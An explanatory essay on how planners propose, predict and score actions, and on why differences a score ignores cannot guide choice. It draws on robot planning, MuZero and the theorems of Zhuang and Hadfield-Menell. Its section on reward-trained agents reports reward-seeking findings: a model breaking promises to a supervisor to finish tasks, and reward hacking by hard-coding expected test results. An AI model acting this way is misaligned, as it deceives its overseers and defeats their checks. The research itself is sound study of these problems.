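# The limits of planning by a scoring function

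## How a planner proposes, predicts and scores actions

In artificial intelligence and psychology, planning means choosing what to do by first predicting what the possible actions would lead to. A chess program plans when it tries moves on an internal board, and a traveller plans when she compares two train connections. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of chess machines with a 1950 paper by Claude Shannon. Shannon's machine would search through its own moves and the opponent's replies, then score the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula that gives a position a number. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, added a method for dropping a move once it had proof that another was better. AlphaGo, the first program to play Go at a superhuman level, used neural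 networks to score positions and suggest moves.

An agent that picks the plan with the highest score seems able to weigh only what the score covers. If the score counts minutes, then noise and broken vases should play no part in the choice. Whether this is right depends on how the parts of the planner fit together, because the planner can drop an action at several points before scoring it.

### A robot with four routes

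Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a park. It could take a road that goes the long way round, a footpath that skirts a flower bed, or a slightly shorter line straight across the bed. The shortest route goes through a gate that the city added to the park wall after a surveyor drew the robot's map. The designer wants fast deliveries and scores each route only by its predicted travel time, with a minus sign in front so that a shorter time gives a higher score.

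| Route | True outcome | Predicted outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | −12 |
| Footpath | 9 minutes | 9 minutes | −9 |
| Across the flower bed | 8 minutes, flowers crushed | 8 minutes, flowers crushed | −8 |
| Through the gate | 5 minutes | None (the map shows a solid wall) | None |

If the robot considers every route on its map, it drives over the flowers. Four steps lead there.

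The robot first needs some routes to compare. A planner draws possible actions from a *proposal distribution*, which sets the probability of drawing each one. The actions it draws and scores in one decision form the *candidate set*. If the robot draws only the road and the footpath for this trip, then the line across the flower bed is an *unproposed action*, one that is possible but not in the candidate set. The robot then avoids the flowers by chance, because it didn't draw the route that crosses them.

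Next, the *world model* predicts what each candidate action would lead to. Here it consists of a map and some driving speeds. Driving through the gate is an *unrepresented action*, one that the world model leaves out or cannot tell apart from another. Drawing more candidates would not help much. A planner that draws raw steering commands might happen to draw some that lead through the gate, but its model would predict a collision because it treats the gate like any other stretch of wall.

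Then the *scoring function*, or *score* for short, gives each candidate a number and the planner picks the highest. Write $C$ for the candidate set, $\hat{y}(a)$ for the predicted outcome of action $a$, and $S$ for the score. The choice is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in C} S(\hat{y}(a)).$$

Much of the literature minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a score, which is equivalent because the cost is the score with its sign flipped. The crushed flowers are an *unscored difference*, a difference between two outcomes that leaves the score unchanged. This robot's world model predicts the crushed flowers, but the score has no term for them.

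Finally the robot acts, and it may plan again. In model predictive control, the usual scheme for robots, the planner carries out only the first action of its best sequence, discards the rest and searches again from the new situation. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) explains that each new observation corrects for errors in the model's predictions. A robot that finds the footpath flooded can turn back. But planning again doesn't correct how the robot treats the flowers, because a second search with the same score ranks the same routes in the same order.

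Separate pieces of software can propose actions and predict their results. In one of the experiments with a simulated robot arm in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026), a network that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to movements proposed eight candidate sequences at every step. A world model, which could not propose movements itself, then predicted the result of each sequence.

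### Reward, score and value estimate

These three numbers are easy to mix up, partly because in some systems two of them coincide.

A *reward* is the signal that an environment or a designer gives for what has happened. It can be used to train an agent, or a planner can predict it and use the prediction as its score. A planner can also work without a reward. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) examines systems that receive a picture of the desired result instead. An encoder turns that picture into a list of numbers, the world model predicts a corresponding list for the outcome of each candidate, and the score is how close the two lists are.

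Reaching a goal can require moving away from it first. A robot arm that has to fetch an object, for example, must often position its gripper before it grasps, which can take it further from the target picture for a while. To measure the effect of this kind of mismatch between distance and progress, Alrasheed and Azam's team removed every other source of error. They replaced the learned world model with the simulator itself, so that each prediction was exact, and scored candidates by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when the target was twenty steps away. This is partly because good and poor candidates can end up about equally far from a distant target, so their scores hardly differ.

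A *value estimate* is a learned guess of the total future reward from a state or an action. For example, if a chess program gets its reward only at the end of the game, a queen sacrifice that forces mate three moves later earns no immediate reward, but a good value estimate for the resulting position is close to the reward for winning.

The value estimate often serves as one ingredient of the score. A planner cannot predict forever, so it adds up predicted reward as far as it looks and lets the estimate stand in for the rest. *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) sets out planning in this form. For a plan that covers $H$ steps from now, the score is

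$$S = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^i R(\hat{s}_i) + \gamma^H V(\hat{s}_H),$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the predicted state after $i$ steps, $R$ the reward, $V$ the value estimate, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. Say the delivery robot gets a reward of −1 per minute, looks three minutes ahead along the footpath with $\gamma = 1$, and guesses that six more minutes will remain from there. The predicted reward is −3, the value estimate −6 and the score −9. If the robot learned its estimate in a dry summer and it is now November, the score can be wrong even though the map and the reward are both right. And since $V$ is itself a guess about reward, it carries the score further into the future without adding anything new to what the score counts.

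### Model-free and model-based choice

The robot could also do without a map. It might store the average reward from past trips on each route and take the route with the highest average. This is *model-free* choice, which relies on values stored from past reward. *Model-based* choice predicts and scores consequences, as in the four steps above. The two robots behave alike in a park that never changes. When someone tells them that a tree has fallen across the footpath, the model-based robot marks its map and takes another route the same morning. The model-free robot decides almost instantly, but it can't use the report and has to make some slow trips before the footpath's average falls enough for it to switch. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the same trade-off in people: the model-based system is slow and computationally demanding but can find good actions in new situations, while the model-free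 system is quick but needs experience.

Psychologists try to distinguish model-free from model-based learning with the *two-step task*. A participant picks one of two pictures. Each usually leads to its own second screen and occasionally to the other one, where a second choice may pay out money. Suppose the chosen picture leads to the screen it seldom reaches, and the participant wins. A purely model-free learner has a reason to pick that picture again, because money followed it, while a model-based learner has a reason to switch, because the other picture usually leads to the screen that paid. The study that introduced the task found a mixture of both patterns in people. The same review reports that later work has made these patterns harder to interpret, because a more sophisticated model-free learner can make choices that look model-based, and a planner with wrong assumptions about the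 task can look model-free.

In one account of human planning, people combine the two by searching forward to a certain depth and then using habitual stored values for anything beyond it. The formula above has the same structure.

### Where the candidates come from

A robot choosing among four routes can check them all. With $K$ options at each of $N$ decisions, there are $K^N$ possible sequences, so four options at each of ten junctions give more than a million. Planners therefore score only a sample of the sequences, and the sampling method determines which actions are scored.

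The simplest method is to draw sequences of actions at random, run each through the world model and keep the one with the highest score. If one sequence in a thousand would succeed, 300 independent draws include a successful one about 26% of the time, while 9,000 draws almost always do. The average of this percentage over many decisions is the *candidate coverage*, the share of decisions in which at least one sequence in the candidate set would succeed. Random drawing takes many runs of the world model because it ignores the structure of the problem and doesn't use earlier draws to guide later ones.

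The *cross-entropy method* instead works in rounds, each time sampling a batch, keeping the best few (the *elites*), and refitting the proposal distribution to them. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) demonstrates it on a puzzle where the goal is to find a hidden string of ten bits, five ones and then five zeros, given only the number of places where each guess matches. The method starts with a 50% chance of a one in every place, draws 50 strings, keeps the top tenth, and sets the new probability for each place to the share of kept strings that have a one there. The cut-off for the top tenth was 7 matches in the first round, 9 in the second and all 10 in the third. By then, after 150 draws, the probabilities had settled on the hidden string, one of 1,024 possible strings.

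After the first round of that puzzle, four of the ten places already had a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the method in this plain form could never again draw a string that differed there. All four happened to be right, but if one had been wrong, no later round could have drawn a winning string.

Robot planners apply the same procedure to bell curves over movements. The planners in *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draw 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and keep 10, so they score 9,000 plans for each decision. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses the same number of sequences and rounds but keeps 30, and notes that the method becomes harder to apply as the space of actions grows. Zhang and Li point out that the planner executes the average of the final elites without ever having scored that average. If half the elites pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the average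 heads for the tree. After a long search the elites tend to resemble one another, so averaging them usually does little harm. In a simulated maze with the full search, executing the average succeeded in 77.1% of episodes and executing the top-scored candidate in 75.7%.

*Tree search* builds plans one action at a time, branching at each state it reaches, and the art lies in deciding which branch to extend next. MuZero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind that learns its own model of a game, guides the search with two learned quantities, a policy that gives each action a prior probability and a value estimate for each state. At a state $s$ it follows the action with the highest

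$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result so far of the simulated continuations through $a$, $\pi$ is the prior probability, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried an action, and $c$ weights the bonus against $Q$. The search tries actions with a high prior early, and an action's bonus shrinks as the search tries it more often. After the search, the program chooses its move according to these counts.

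In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) tested how many of the available actions such a search needs to consider. Their version samples a few actions at each branching point, mostly ones the policy rates as likely. In Go, which has 362 possible moves including the pass, a program that sampled 50 moves played almost as well as one that could search all of them. In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, which has 18 actions, two samples were too few and three were nearly enough. These results come from single training runs, so the exact thresholds may differ in other runs. Hubert and colleagues also note that when ordinary MuZero has time for only a few simulations, it visits only the moves with a high prior, even though every legal move is available to it.

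### Telling the failures apart

When a planner chooses a bad plan, the mistake may lie in which candidates it drew or in how it ranked them. Jia and colleagues separate the two by taking a plan that they know works and computing the score the planner would give it. If that plan scores better than every candidate the planner tried, they count a *search failure*, because the planner would have picked the good plan had it drawn it. Otherwise they count a *scoring failure*, because the planner ranked some candidate it tried at least as high as a real solution. They compute the score on both the predicted outcome and the outcome the simulator actually reaches, since a sound scoring rule can still rank plans badly when the predictions are wrong. For example, if rain has turned the flower bed to mud and crossing it really takes 15 minutes, that route ranks first on its predicted outcome, at −8,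 but last on its real one, at −15.

On a dry day, the flower bed case fits neither description. The robot considered the route, correctly predicted the result, including the damage to the flowers, and ranked the route by the rule it had. Measured in minutes, it did well. Is this a limit on every agent that plans by a score, or was the robot's designer just careless? Does the limit also apply to people, who compare options before they act but whose score nobody wrote down? What happens to whatever the score leaves out, given that the robot flattens the flowers on every trip although none of its numbers represents them?

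## The argument: a difference the score does not register cannot guide a choice

The delivery robot flattens the flowers because crossing them takes the same number of minutes whether or not it crushes them. More generally, a planner with world model $f$ takes the action $a$ in the candidate set $C$ with the highest score $S(f(a))$. Within a single decision, an action can affect the result only if it is in $C$, and then only through the score of its predicted outcome. So an action can fail to count because the planner didn't draw it, because the model doesn't distinguish it from another action, or because the score ignores the difference between their predicted outcomes. Fixing one of these limits doesn't fix the other two.

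### Three separate limits

If $a$ is not in $C$, then $S(f(a))$ doesn't appear anywhere in the comparison. The action could be a hundred times better than its rivals and the planner would choose the same rival. How often this happens depends on the proposal distribution. If each draw produces $a$ with probability $p$, and the draws are independent, then $N$ draws include it at least once with probability

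$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

For $p = 0.02$ this is 33% with 20 draws, 87% with 100, and just over 95% with 149. If $p$ is zero, no number of draws helps. The formula doesn't fit the cross-entropy method or tree search, because both use early scores to choose later draws. A high-scoring neighbour can then lead the search to an action it would hardly ever have drawn at the start.

An unrepresented action can be in the candidate set and still not be compared fairly. Suppose the world model predicts the same outcome for $a$ and $b$. Then $S(f(a)) = S(f(b))$ for every possible $S$, so improving the score cannot separate them. The planner might still pick the better one, but only through its rule for breaking ties. The gate in the park wall is a different case, because the model predicts a collision there and the gate therefore gets a lower score.

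Designers can't avoid this by listing every effect of every action. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock gives the example of striking a match, which also displaces some air, slightly warms the atmosphere, and leaves one match fewer in the box. A planner that kept track of all this would never finish, so its designer leaves most of it out, and which effects are safe to leave out depends on the problem. Feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier, which hardly ever matters. But if the cat is balanced on a board that will give way under a little more weight, a good plan has to move the cat or reinforce the board first. A planner that doesn't represent weight would predict a fed cat either way. If its score counts effort, it would rank the plan that reinforces the board below the plan that doesn't, because it can't predict any benefit from the extra work. Pollock concludes that an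 agent has to work out consequences while it plans, guided by the problem in front of it, instead of relying on a list written beforehand.

A difference that the score doesn't register can't guide the choice, even if the model works and every candidate is available. If $S$ depends only on minutes, we can swap any predicted outcome for another with the same number of minutes without changing any score or the choice. For example, the robot would take the same route if gravel that is equally quick to cross replaced the tulips. The tulips could still affect the choice if they were wet and slowed the wheels, because the added minutes would change the score.

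When two plans differ only in something the score leaves out, they get the same score, but the planner still has to choose one. Suppose a route across the flower bed and a route across the grass both take 8 minutes, and only the first does any harm. If the score doesn't count that harm, the routes tie. Many programs break ties by taking whichever option comes first in the list, so if the list is alphabetical, they choose "across the flower bed" over "across the grass".

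### A loss that the agent's own record cannot explain

An agent can pull one of three levers. Lever 0 never pays, lever 2 always pays \$10, and lever 1 pays \$10 with a probability we choose. The agent's search compares only levers 0 and 1. Its world model predicts that no lever pays anything, so levers 0 and 1 both score zero. The agent breaks ties in favour of lever 0, so it will pull lever 0 forever and earn nothing.

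*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction, with abstract states in place of levers, to divide the \$10 loss between the agent's search and its world model. Lever 2 is an unproposed action, and lever 1 is an unrepresented one because the model can't tell it apart from lever 0. The test is to give the agent a correct model and leave its search unchanged. If lever 1 always pays, the agent now pulls it and gets the full \$10, so the model caused the whole loss. If lever 1 never pays, the correct model changes nothing, so the narrow search caused the whole loss. If lever 1 pays 30% of the time, the correct model brings in \$3 on average, and the search accounts for the other \$7.

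With the faulty model, though, the agent pulls lever 0 in all of these cases, so its record of play is the same in each. Zhu and colleagues prove that any estimate of the split from that record must be off by at least \$5 in the worst case, which is no better than guessing that the split is even. A longer record doesn't help, because the world model predicts that lever 0 pays nothing and is right every time.

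The construction also works for a planner that samples. Suppose the agent imagines $N$ pulls of each lever, then takes the lever with the higher average. Under the faulty model every imagined pull returns zero, so the agent sticks to lever 0 even if real pulls of lever 1 would pay every time. Under a correct model it takes lever 1 if at least one imagined pull of that lever pays, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. This is the same formula as for unproposed actions, but here the agent always considers lever 1, and $p$ is the chance that a single imagined pull of it pays. With $p = 0.3$ and five imagined pulls, the agent takes lever 1 in 83% of cases and earns about \$2.50 on average.

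Someone has to pull lever 1 to find out, and one pull may not be enough, because a lever that pays 30% of the time usually pays nothing. Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of cases in simulated worlds. The cases in each pair had the same learned model and the same past experience but differed in what one untried action would do. The researchers attributed the failure correctly 50.25% of the time from past experience alone, which is about chance, and every time with evidence from targeted trials. But the agent in the example would not run such a trial by itself, since its model gives lever 1 no higher score than lever 0.

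### What a sample of actions guarantees

Hubert and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for planners that search only some of their options, but it is easy to overinterpret. Their program, Sampled MuZero, considers $K$ sampled actions at each branching point.

A full search starts with the prior probabilities $\pi$ and produces an improved policy that shifts probability towards actions with good results. One common rule multiplies each prior by a factor that grows with the action's estimated value $Q$:

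$$I(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\tau},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the shift more drastic. When the planner has drawn only $K$ actions from a proposal distribution $\beta$, it can compute

$$\hat{I}(a) \propto \frac{\hat\beta(a)}{\beta(a)}\,\pi(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\tau},$$

where $\hat\beta(a)$ is the share of the $K$ draws that landed on $a$. The division by $\beta$ is a correction. An action that the proposal distribution favours four to one turns up about four times as often, and without the division it would get that advantage on top of its prior. For an action that never turned up, $\hat\beta$ is zero, so $\hat{I}$ is zero as well.

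Hubert and colleagues prove that $\hat{I}$ converges to $I$ as $K$ goes to infinity. For large $K$ the error is roughly normal, and its variance depends on the ratio between the probability the full search would assign to an action and the probability of proposing that action. The estimate is therefore least reliable in the case that matters most, when the full search would favour an action that is seldom proposed.

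The theorem doesn't guarantee that 20 or 50 samples will include any particular action, and it doesn't cover an action that has no chance of being sampled. It also compares the sampled search only with a full search that uses the same learned model and value estimates. If the model is wrong about a move, the sampled search converges to the same mistake as the full one. So the guarantee concerns unproposed actions and doesn't address the other two limits.

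Training also loosens the limit on unproposed actions, because the program trains its policy towards the results of its searches. An action with $p = 0.02$ has a 33% chance of appearing in one search with 20 independent draws, but a 98% chance of appearing at least once in ten such searches. If the program draws a good move even once and gives it a high value, it becomes more likely to propose that move next time.

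### Whether an action needs a reward to count

A planner can weigh actions that bring it no reward, as simple arithmetic shows. The stronger claim people sometimes make, that an agent can weigh only the actions that bring it reward, is therefore false for planners.

If the delivery robot can also stay in its depot, that option scores 0 because it takes no travel time. The best route scores −8, so the robot stays where it is and never delivers a parcel. This happens even though nobody rewarded it for staying, because 0 is higher than any negative score.

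Planning also carries value back to steps that earn nothing themselves. Suppose the gate in the park wall is on the robot's map but locked, and the key hangs in a shed. The robot gets a reward of 10 for driving through the gate and delivering the parcel, and nothing for anything else. A standard method called value iteration computes the value of each state $s$ from the values of the states $s'$ that can follow it:

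$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, standing at the open gate has value 10, standing at the locked gate with the key has value 9, and standing in the shed with the key still on its hook has value 8.1. The robot fetches the key although it has never been rewarded for fetching keys. It needs only a world model that connects the key to the gate.

The strong claim goes wrong in another way when the scorer is a neural network, because such a network returns a number for any input of the right format. A network trained to predict how people rate English answers will also return a rating for an answer in Welsh. If the score "doesn't cover" Welsh answers, the number may be the same for every Welsh answer, which leaves the planner indifferent between them. Or the number may vary with the Welsh text in ways that no training example supports, which gives the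 planner a definite but unfounded preference. The second case is often the better description of a learned scorer. It is also more troublesome, because choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to select one that the scorer overrates.

A planner can therefore weigh an action that nobody has rewarded, if its model links the action to something that changes the score. But a difference that the score does not register still cannot guide its choice.

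### Agents trained by reward

So far the score has been an explicit part of the agent, but many agents don't plan this way. Their designers train a neural network with rewards, and the finished network maps situations directly to actions. The reward isn't necessarily a score that the finished network uses, so the network's actions may depend on things the reward doesn't cover.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, attacked this step in an essay called *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. His claim is that training by reward doesn't generally produce one. In the simplest of the algorithms he has in mind, REINFORCE, each reward $R$ changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

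$$\Delta\theta = \alpha R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the steps. A positive reward makes the action that came before it more likely in similar situations. The reward appears in this update, but it doesn't appear in $\pi_\theta$, which is all the network uses when it acts.

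TurnTrout gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen whatever led the robot to do that, such as a tendency to grab trash that appears in the middle of the camera image. They don't strengthen reasoning about the button, because the robot wasn't doing any. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would turn the robot into something that presses buttons, and less trash would end up in the can.

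TurnTrout argues that training selects for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for pursuing reward itself. This is his reply to the obvious objection that training keeps what earns reward, and so must select for agents that pursue it. If an agent gets its reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, then training favours pursuing red objects as much as pursuing reward. He also points to evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced people who mostly want other things.

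If he is right, the reward doesn't determine what a trained network can take into account. A network that has learned to seek red things responds to redness, although its reward function has no term for colour. If the network compares options at all, the argument about unscored differences would apply to whatever it has learned to pursue, which we couldn't infer from the reward.

In 2023 TurnTrout added a note limiting the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE. He expects that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, would optimize reward. He doesn't expect the same of a tree search that uses a neural network to judge positions. He suspects that whether an agent optimizes reward depends on how much of its computation goes into searching when it acts.

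Contributors to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) disagree about search. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, picks moves by their estimated chance of winning, and winning is its reward. With *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and a second program returns the one a reward model scores highest. In both cases the score is predicted reward, so all three limits apply directly.

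One contributor also challenges the claim in the kind of case it is meant to cover. In the example, a machine has two arms, and at first only the left one gives a reward. A network that receives no input learns through REINFORCE to pull the left arm. If the experimenter stops training and switches the arms, the network keeps pulling left. The experimenter then trains a different network in the same way, but feeds it the history of its rewards and switches the arms from time to time. After a switch, this network pulls the wrong arm perhaps five times and then changes to the other, even though its weights no longer change. The training algorithm has no model of the machine, but it has produced a network that tracks where the reward is.

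This shows that we can't use the kind of algorithm that trained a network to infer how it makes choices. The game can't test whether the network would pick reward over the task, because the task is to pull the arm that gives reward. A network that pursued reward would behave identically to one that pursued whichever arm had recently been giving it.

In 2025, TurnTrout acknowledged that language models pose a harder problem for his argument. He had argued that thoughts about reward couldn't take hold early in training, since an untrained agent doesn't know what reward is. But a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before anyone starts to reward it. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores the possible consequences in a mathematical toy model. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and in the model enough variety makes up for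 a low initial probability of reasoning about reward. The 2022 essay had allowed for something similar. If training covers both solving mazes and writing sonnets, it reinforces each skill only in its own setting, but it could reinforce thinking about reward in both.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained language models on documents describing what the grader, the program or person that assigns reward, would favour, then tested them in situations where that mattered. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The choice depended heavily on what the model had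 read about the grader, which is hard to explain if the model merely repeats what worked before.

In his later defence, TurnTrout distinguishes pursuing the reward signal for its own sake from finding unintended ways to earn it, such as writing the expected test results into a program. He now considers the first more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it unprompted. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also try to influence the reward signal itself. Breaking a promise to finish a task doesn't meet that standard. But the standard is stricter than necessary for the question of what an agent can weigh, because a model already weighs reward if its beliefs about its grader change what it does.

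### Allowing for options nobody has thought of

An agent that cannot choose an action unless it has been proposed seems helpless when it fails to think of a good one. People in that position often think a bit longer or ask someone. Before we ask whether a planner could do the same, we need to know what it would be looking for, since the best plan may not exist.

Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that outside toy problems the phrase "the optimal plan" has no clear meaning. He imagines an office robot that has to copy a document and take it to one of two offices. Office 1 is easier to reach, so taking the copy there has the higher expected value. But taking it to office 2 and then recharging the battery is a competing plan with a higher expected value still, because a charged battery is worth something. Taking the copy to office 1 and then recharging is even better. As long as the robot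 can add another worthwhile errand, every plan has a better competitor. If the robot adopted only plans with no better competitor, it would do nothing.

Pollock argues that no agent could construct a plan covering the rest of a robot's existence, so the robot cannot rule out further errands by comparing only such plans. If a robot distinguishes just 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings, there are $2^{300}$ possible situations, or about $10^{90}$, and a complete plan has to specify what to do in each. He cites an estimate of $10^{78}$ for the number of elementary particles in the universe.

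The argument is strong against a certain ideal of planning, but it does not refute the rule of taking the highest $S(f(a))$, because a finite candidate set always has a highest score. Pollock shows that "highest" means highest among these candidates, and that there may be no larger set whose winner the planner is approximating. Whether such a set exists depends on the setting. A game of Go ends, and its rules determine the winner, so a best move exists in every position even if nobody can find it. Pollock allows that a simple mail robot might do well by looking for optimal plans.

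For other agents he proposes a more modest rule. Merge all the plans that the agent has adopted but not yet carried out into one *master plan* $M$. When a possible change $\Delta$ comes up, such as adding an errand or replacing one, work out the difference it makes to the expected value of the whole:

$$EV(M \text{ with } \Delta) - EV(M).$$

Under Pollock's rule, the agent makes the change if the difference is positive, and keeps looking as long as there is time. Comparing whole master plans stops the battery from distorting the comparison between the offices, because the robot can add the recharge to the plan for either one. Pollock contrasts his rule with Herbert Simon's better-known 1955 proposal that an agent should set a threshold and accept a plan that reaches it. Simon called this *satisficing*. A satisficer that has found a good enough petrol station stays with it, while Pollock's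 agent switches if it hears of a cheaper one.

Pollock's rule covers what an agent should do with a change once it has come up, and he says that a complete theory would also have to explain how the agent selects changes to consider. An agent can partly solve this problem by treating further search as an action with its own score. Suppose the best route the delivery robot has found takes 8 minutes, and there is a warden at the park entrance. Asking her for a shortcut takes 0.2 minutes, and the robot estimates from past trips a 10% chance that she knows a 5-minute route. Asking therefore saves 0.3 minutes of travel on average and takes 0.2 minutes, so the robot should ask. Her route might go through the gate that is missing from the robot's map. The robot needs only a rough idea of how often the warden has something useful to tell it, and can decide to ask without representing the gate.

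The economist Martin Weitzman worked out a general rule for such searches in 1979. Each place to look has a cost $k$ and a known distribution for the score $X$ of what it might contain. Its *reservation value* is the number $z$ for which

$$k = E[\max(X - z, 0)].$$

The searcher looks first where $z$ is highest and stops once its best score so far is above every remaining $z$. For the warden, $0.2 = 0.1 \times (-5 - z)$ gives $z = -7$. An 8-minute route scores −8, which is below −7, so the robot asks the warden. If it already had a 6.5-minute route, it would drive on without asking.

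The robot can also allow for surprises in its predictions. It might assign a 60% probability to the footpath being clear, 30% to it being flooded, and 10% to anything it hasn't thought of. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed a theory of how such beliefs should change as an agent becomes aware of new possibilities. Its central principle is that a discovery doesn't change the relative odds of the old possibilities. If the robot learns that a fair sometimes blocks the footpath, it might move to 56% clear, 28% flooded, 10% blocked by a fair and 6% for anything else, which keeps a clear path twice as likely as a flooded one.

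Both methods let unknown options influence a decision, but only as a group. Before it asks, the robot can't prefer one unimagined route to another. A robot that has never met a warden also has little basis for its estimates. And it measures the value of searching with the same score it uses for everything else. If the warden's only suggestion were a path that takes 8 minutes and avoids the flowers, a robot that counts minutes would gain nothing from hearing it, so the chance of such an answer gives it no reason to ask.

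## Theory: how options and side effects left out of the score still shape behaviour

A delivery robot that scores routes only by time has no preference about flowers, yet over a year it may crush them on every trip, on one trip in ten, or never. When two routes have equal scores, the proposal distribution can determine which one the robot takes. If avoiding the flowers takes longer, the route that spares them scores worse. Errors in the score can also favour a route unintentionally, and training can adapt an agent to things it cannot represent.

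### Equal scores

Suppose again that the route across the grass and the route across the flower bed both take 8 minutes. A planner can take whichever comes first in its list, or it can choose at random by the same kind of rule that improves a policy in tree search:

$$P(a) \propto q(a)\, e^{S(a)/T},$$

where $q(a)$ is the probability of proposing route $a$, and the score counts for more the lower the *temperature* $T$ is. When the scores are equal, the exponential is the same for both routes and cancels out, whatever the temperature. If the robot learned its proposals from couriers who take the grass nine times in ten, then it takes the grass on 90% of trips and the flower bed on 10%. The couriers' concern for the flowers carries over to a robot whose score can't tell the two routes apart.

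The same formula describes an ideally trained language model. Designers often train a language model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution to this problem, which is the formula above with the original model as $q$ and $\lambda$ as $T$. So if two answers earn the same reward, ideal training doesn't change the odds between them.

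Exact ties are rare, and the temperature $T$ matters when scores differ even slightly. If crossing the flower bed is one second quicker and $T$ is one minute, the robot crosses it on 10.2% of trips instead of 10%. A planner that draws 20 routes and takes the one with the highest score crosses the bed whenever that route is among the 20, which happens on 88% of trips. Small programming choices matter even when scores tie exactly. If the planner draws 20 routes, deletes duplicates and picks at random among the best, it crosses the bed on 44% of trips, because deleting duplicates discards information about how often couriers go that way.

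A designer can therefore protect the flowers by learning the proposals from careful people and keeping the temperature high, but the robot then also copies the couriers' bad habits. If they take the 12-minute road nine times in ten and the 9-minute footpath once, then at $T = 1$ the robot still takes the road on 31% of trips, which adds almost a minute to the average delivery.

### Competition for a shared resource

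When the robot's options tie, the score does not favour going towards the flowers. It favours giving up something unscored when doing so allows more of something scored.

Suppose the robot can divide 10 units of effort between speed, $s$, and care, $c$. The true value to its owner is $\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{c}$, so each extra unit of either adds less than the last. The score is only $\sqrt{s}$. The planner therefore puts all 10 units into speed, for a true value of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, while an even split would give $2\sqrt{5} \approx 4.47$. Although the score doesn't penalise care, the planner puts no effort into it because that effort would raise the score if spent on speed.

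Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this happens quite generally, in a model with these assumptions:

- The world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility is continuous and rises with each of them.
- A constraint limits the attributes jointly, so lowering any one of them makes room to raise another.
- Each attribute has a floor.
- The agent gets a fixed score that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and it eventually pushes that score as high as it can go.

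Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use what that frees up to raise a scored attribute, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final. In the example, the lowest possible value for care is zero, and the loss stops at 3.16.

The second theorem gives the condition for a loss without limit. The condition is that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ to the person is compact, which here means that no attribute can go to infinity while the state stays in the set. If this holds, then for any incomplete score and any $u$, however low, the agent eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that the floor of some ignored attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse.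 If the condition fails, there is an incomplete score that an agent can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Suppose the robot can build up a debt of care by skipping maintenance, so that $c$ can be negative as long as $s + c$ is at most 10. Each unit of speed or care adds 1 to the true value, each unit of debt subtracts 2, and the score counts only speed. With a floor of −5 on $c$, the robot ends with 15 units of speed and a true value of $15 - 10 = 5$. With a floor of −100, it ends at $110 - 200 = -90$. If each unit of debt subtracted only 1, the true value would be 10 at any floor, because the extra speed would exactly offset the damage. The set of acceptable states would then be unbounded, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

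The assumption that every attribute competes with every other is strong. If crossing the grass is as quick as crossing the flower bed, sparing the flowers uses no extra resources, so the theorems do not apply to them. An ignored attribute can also help a scored one. For example, if the robot breaks down with fewer than 2 units of care, the planner allocates 2 units to care, and the true value is $\sqrt{8} + \sqrt{2} \approx 4.24$, not far below the best possible.

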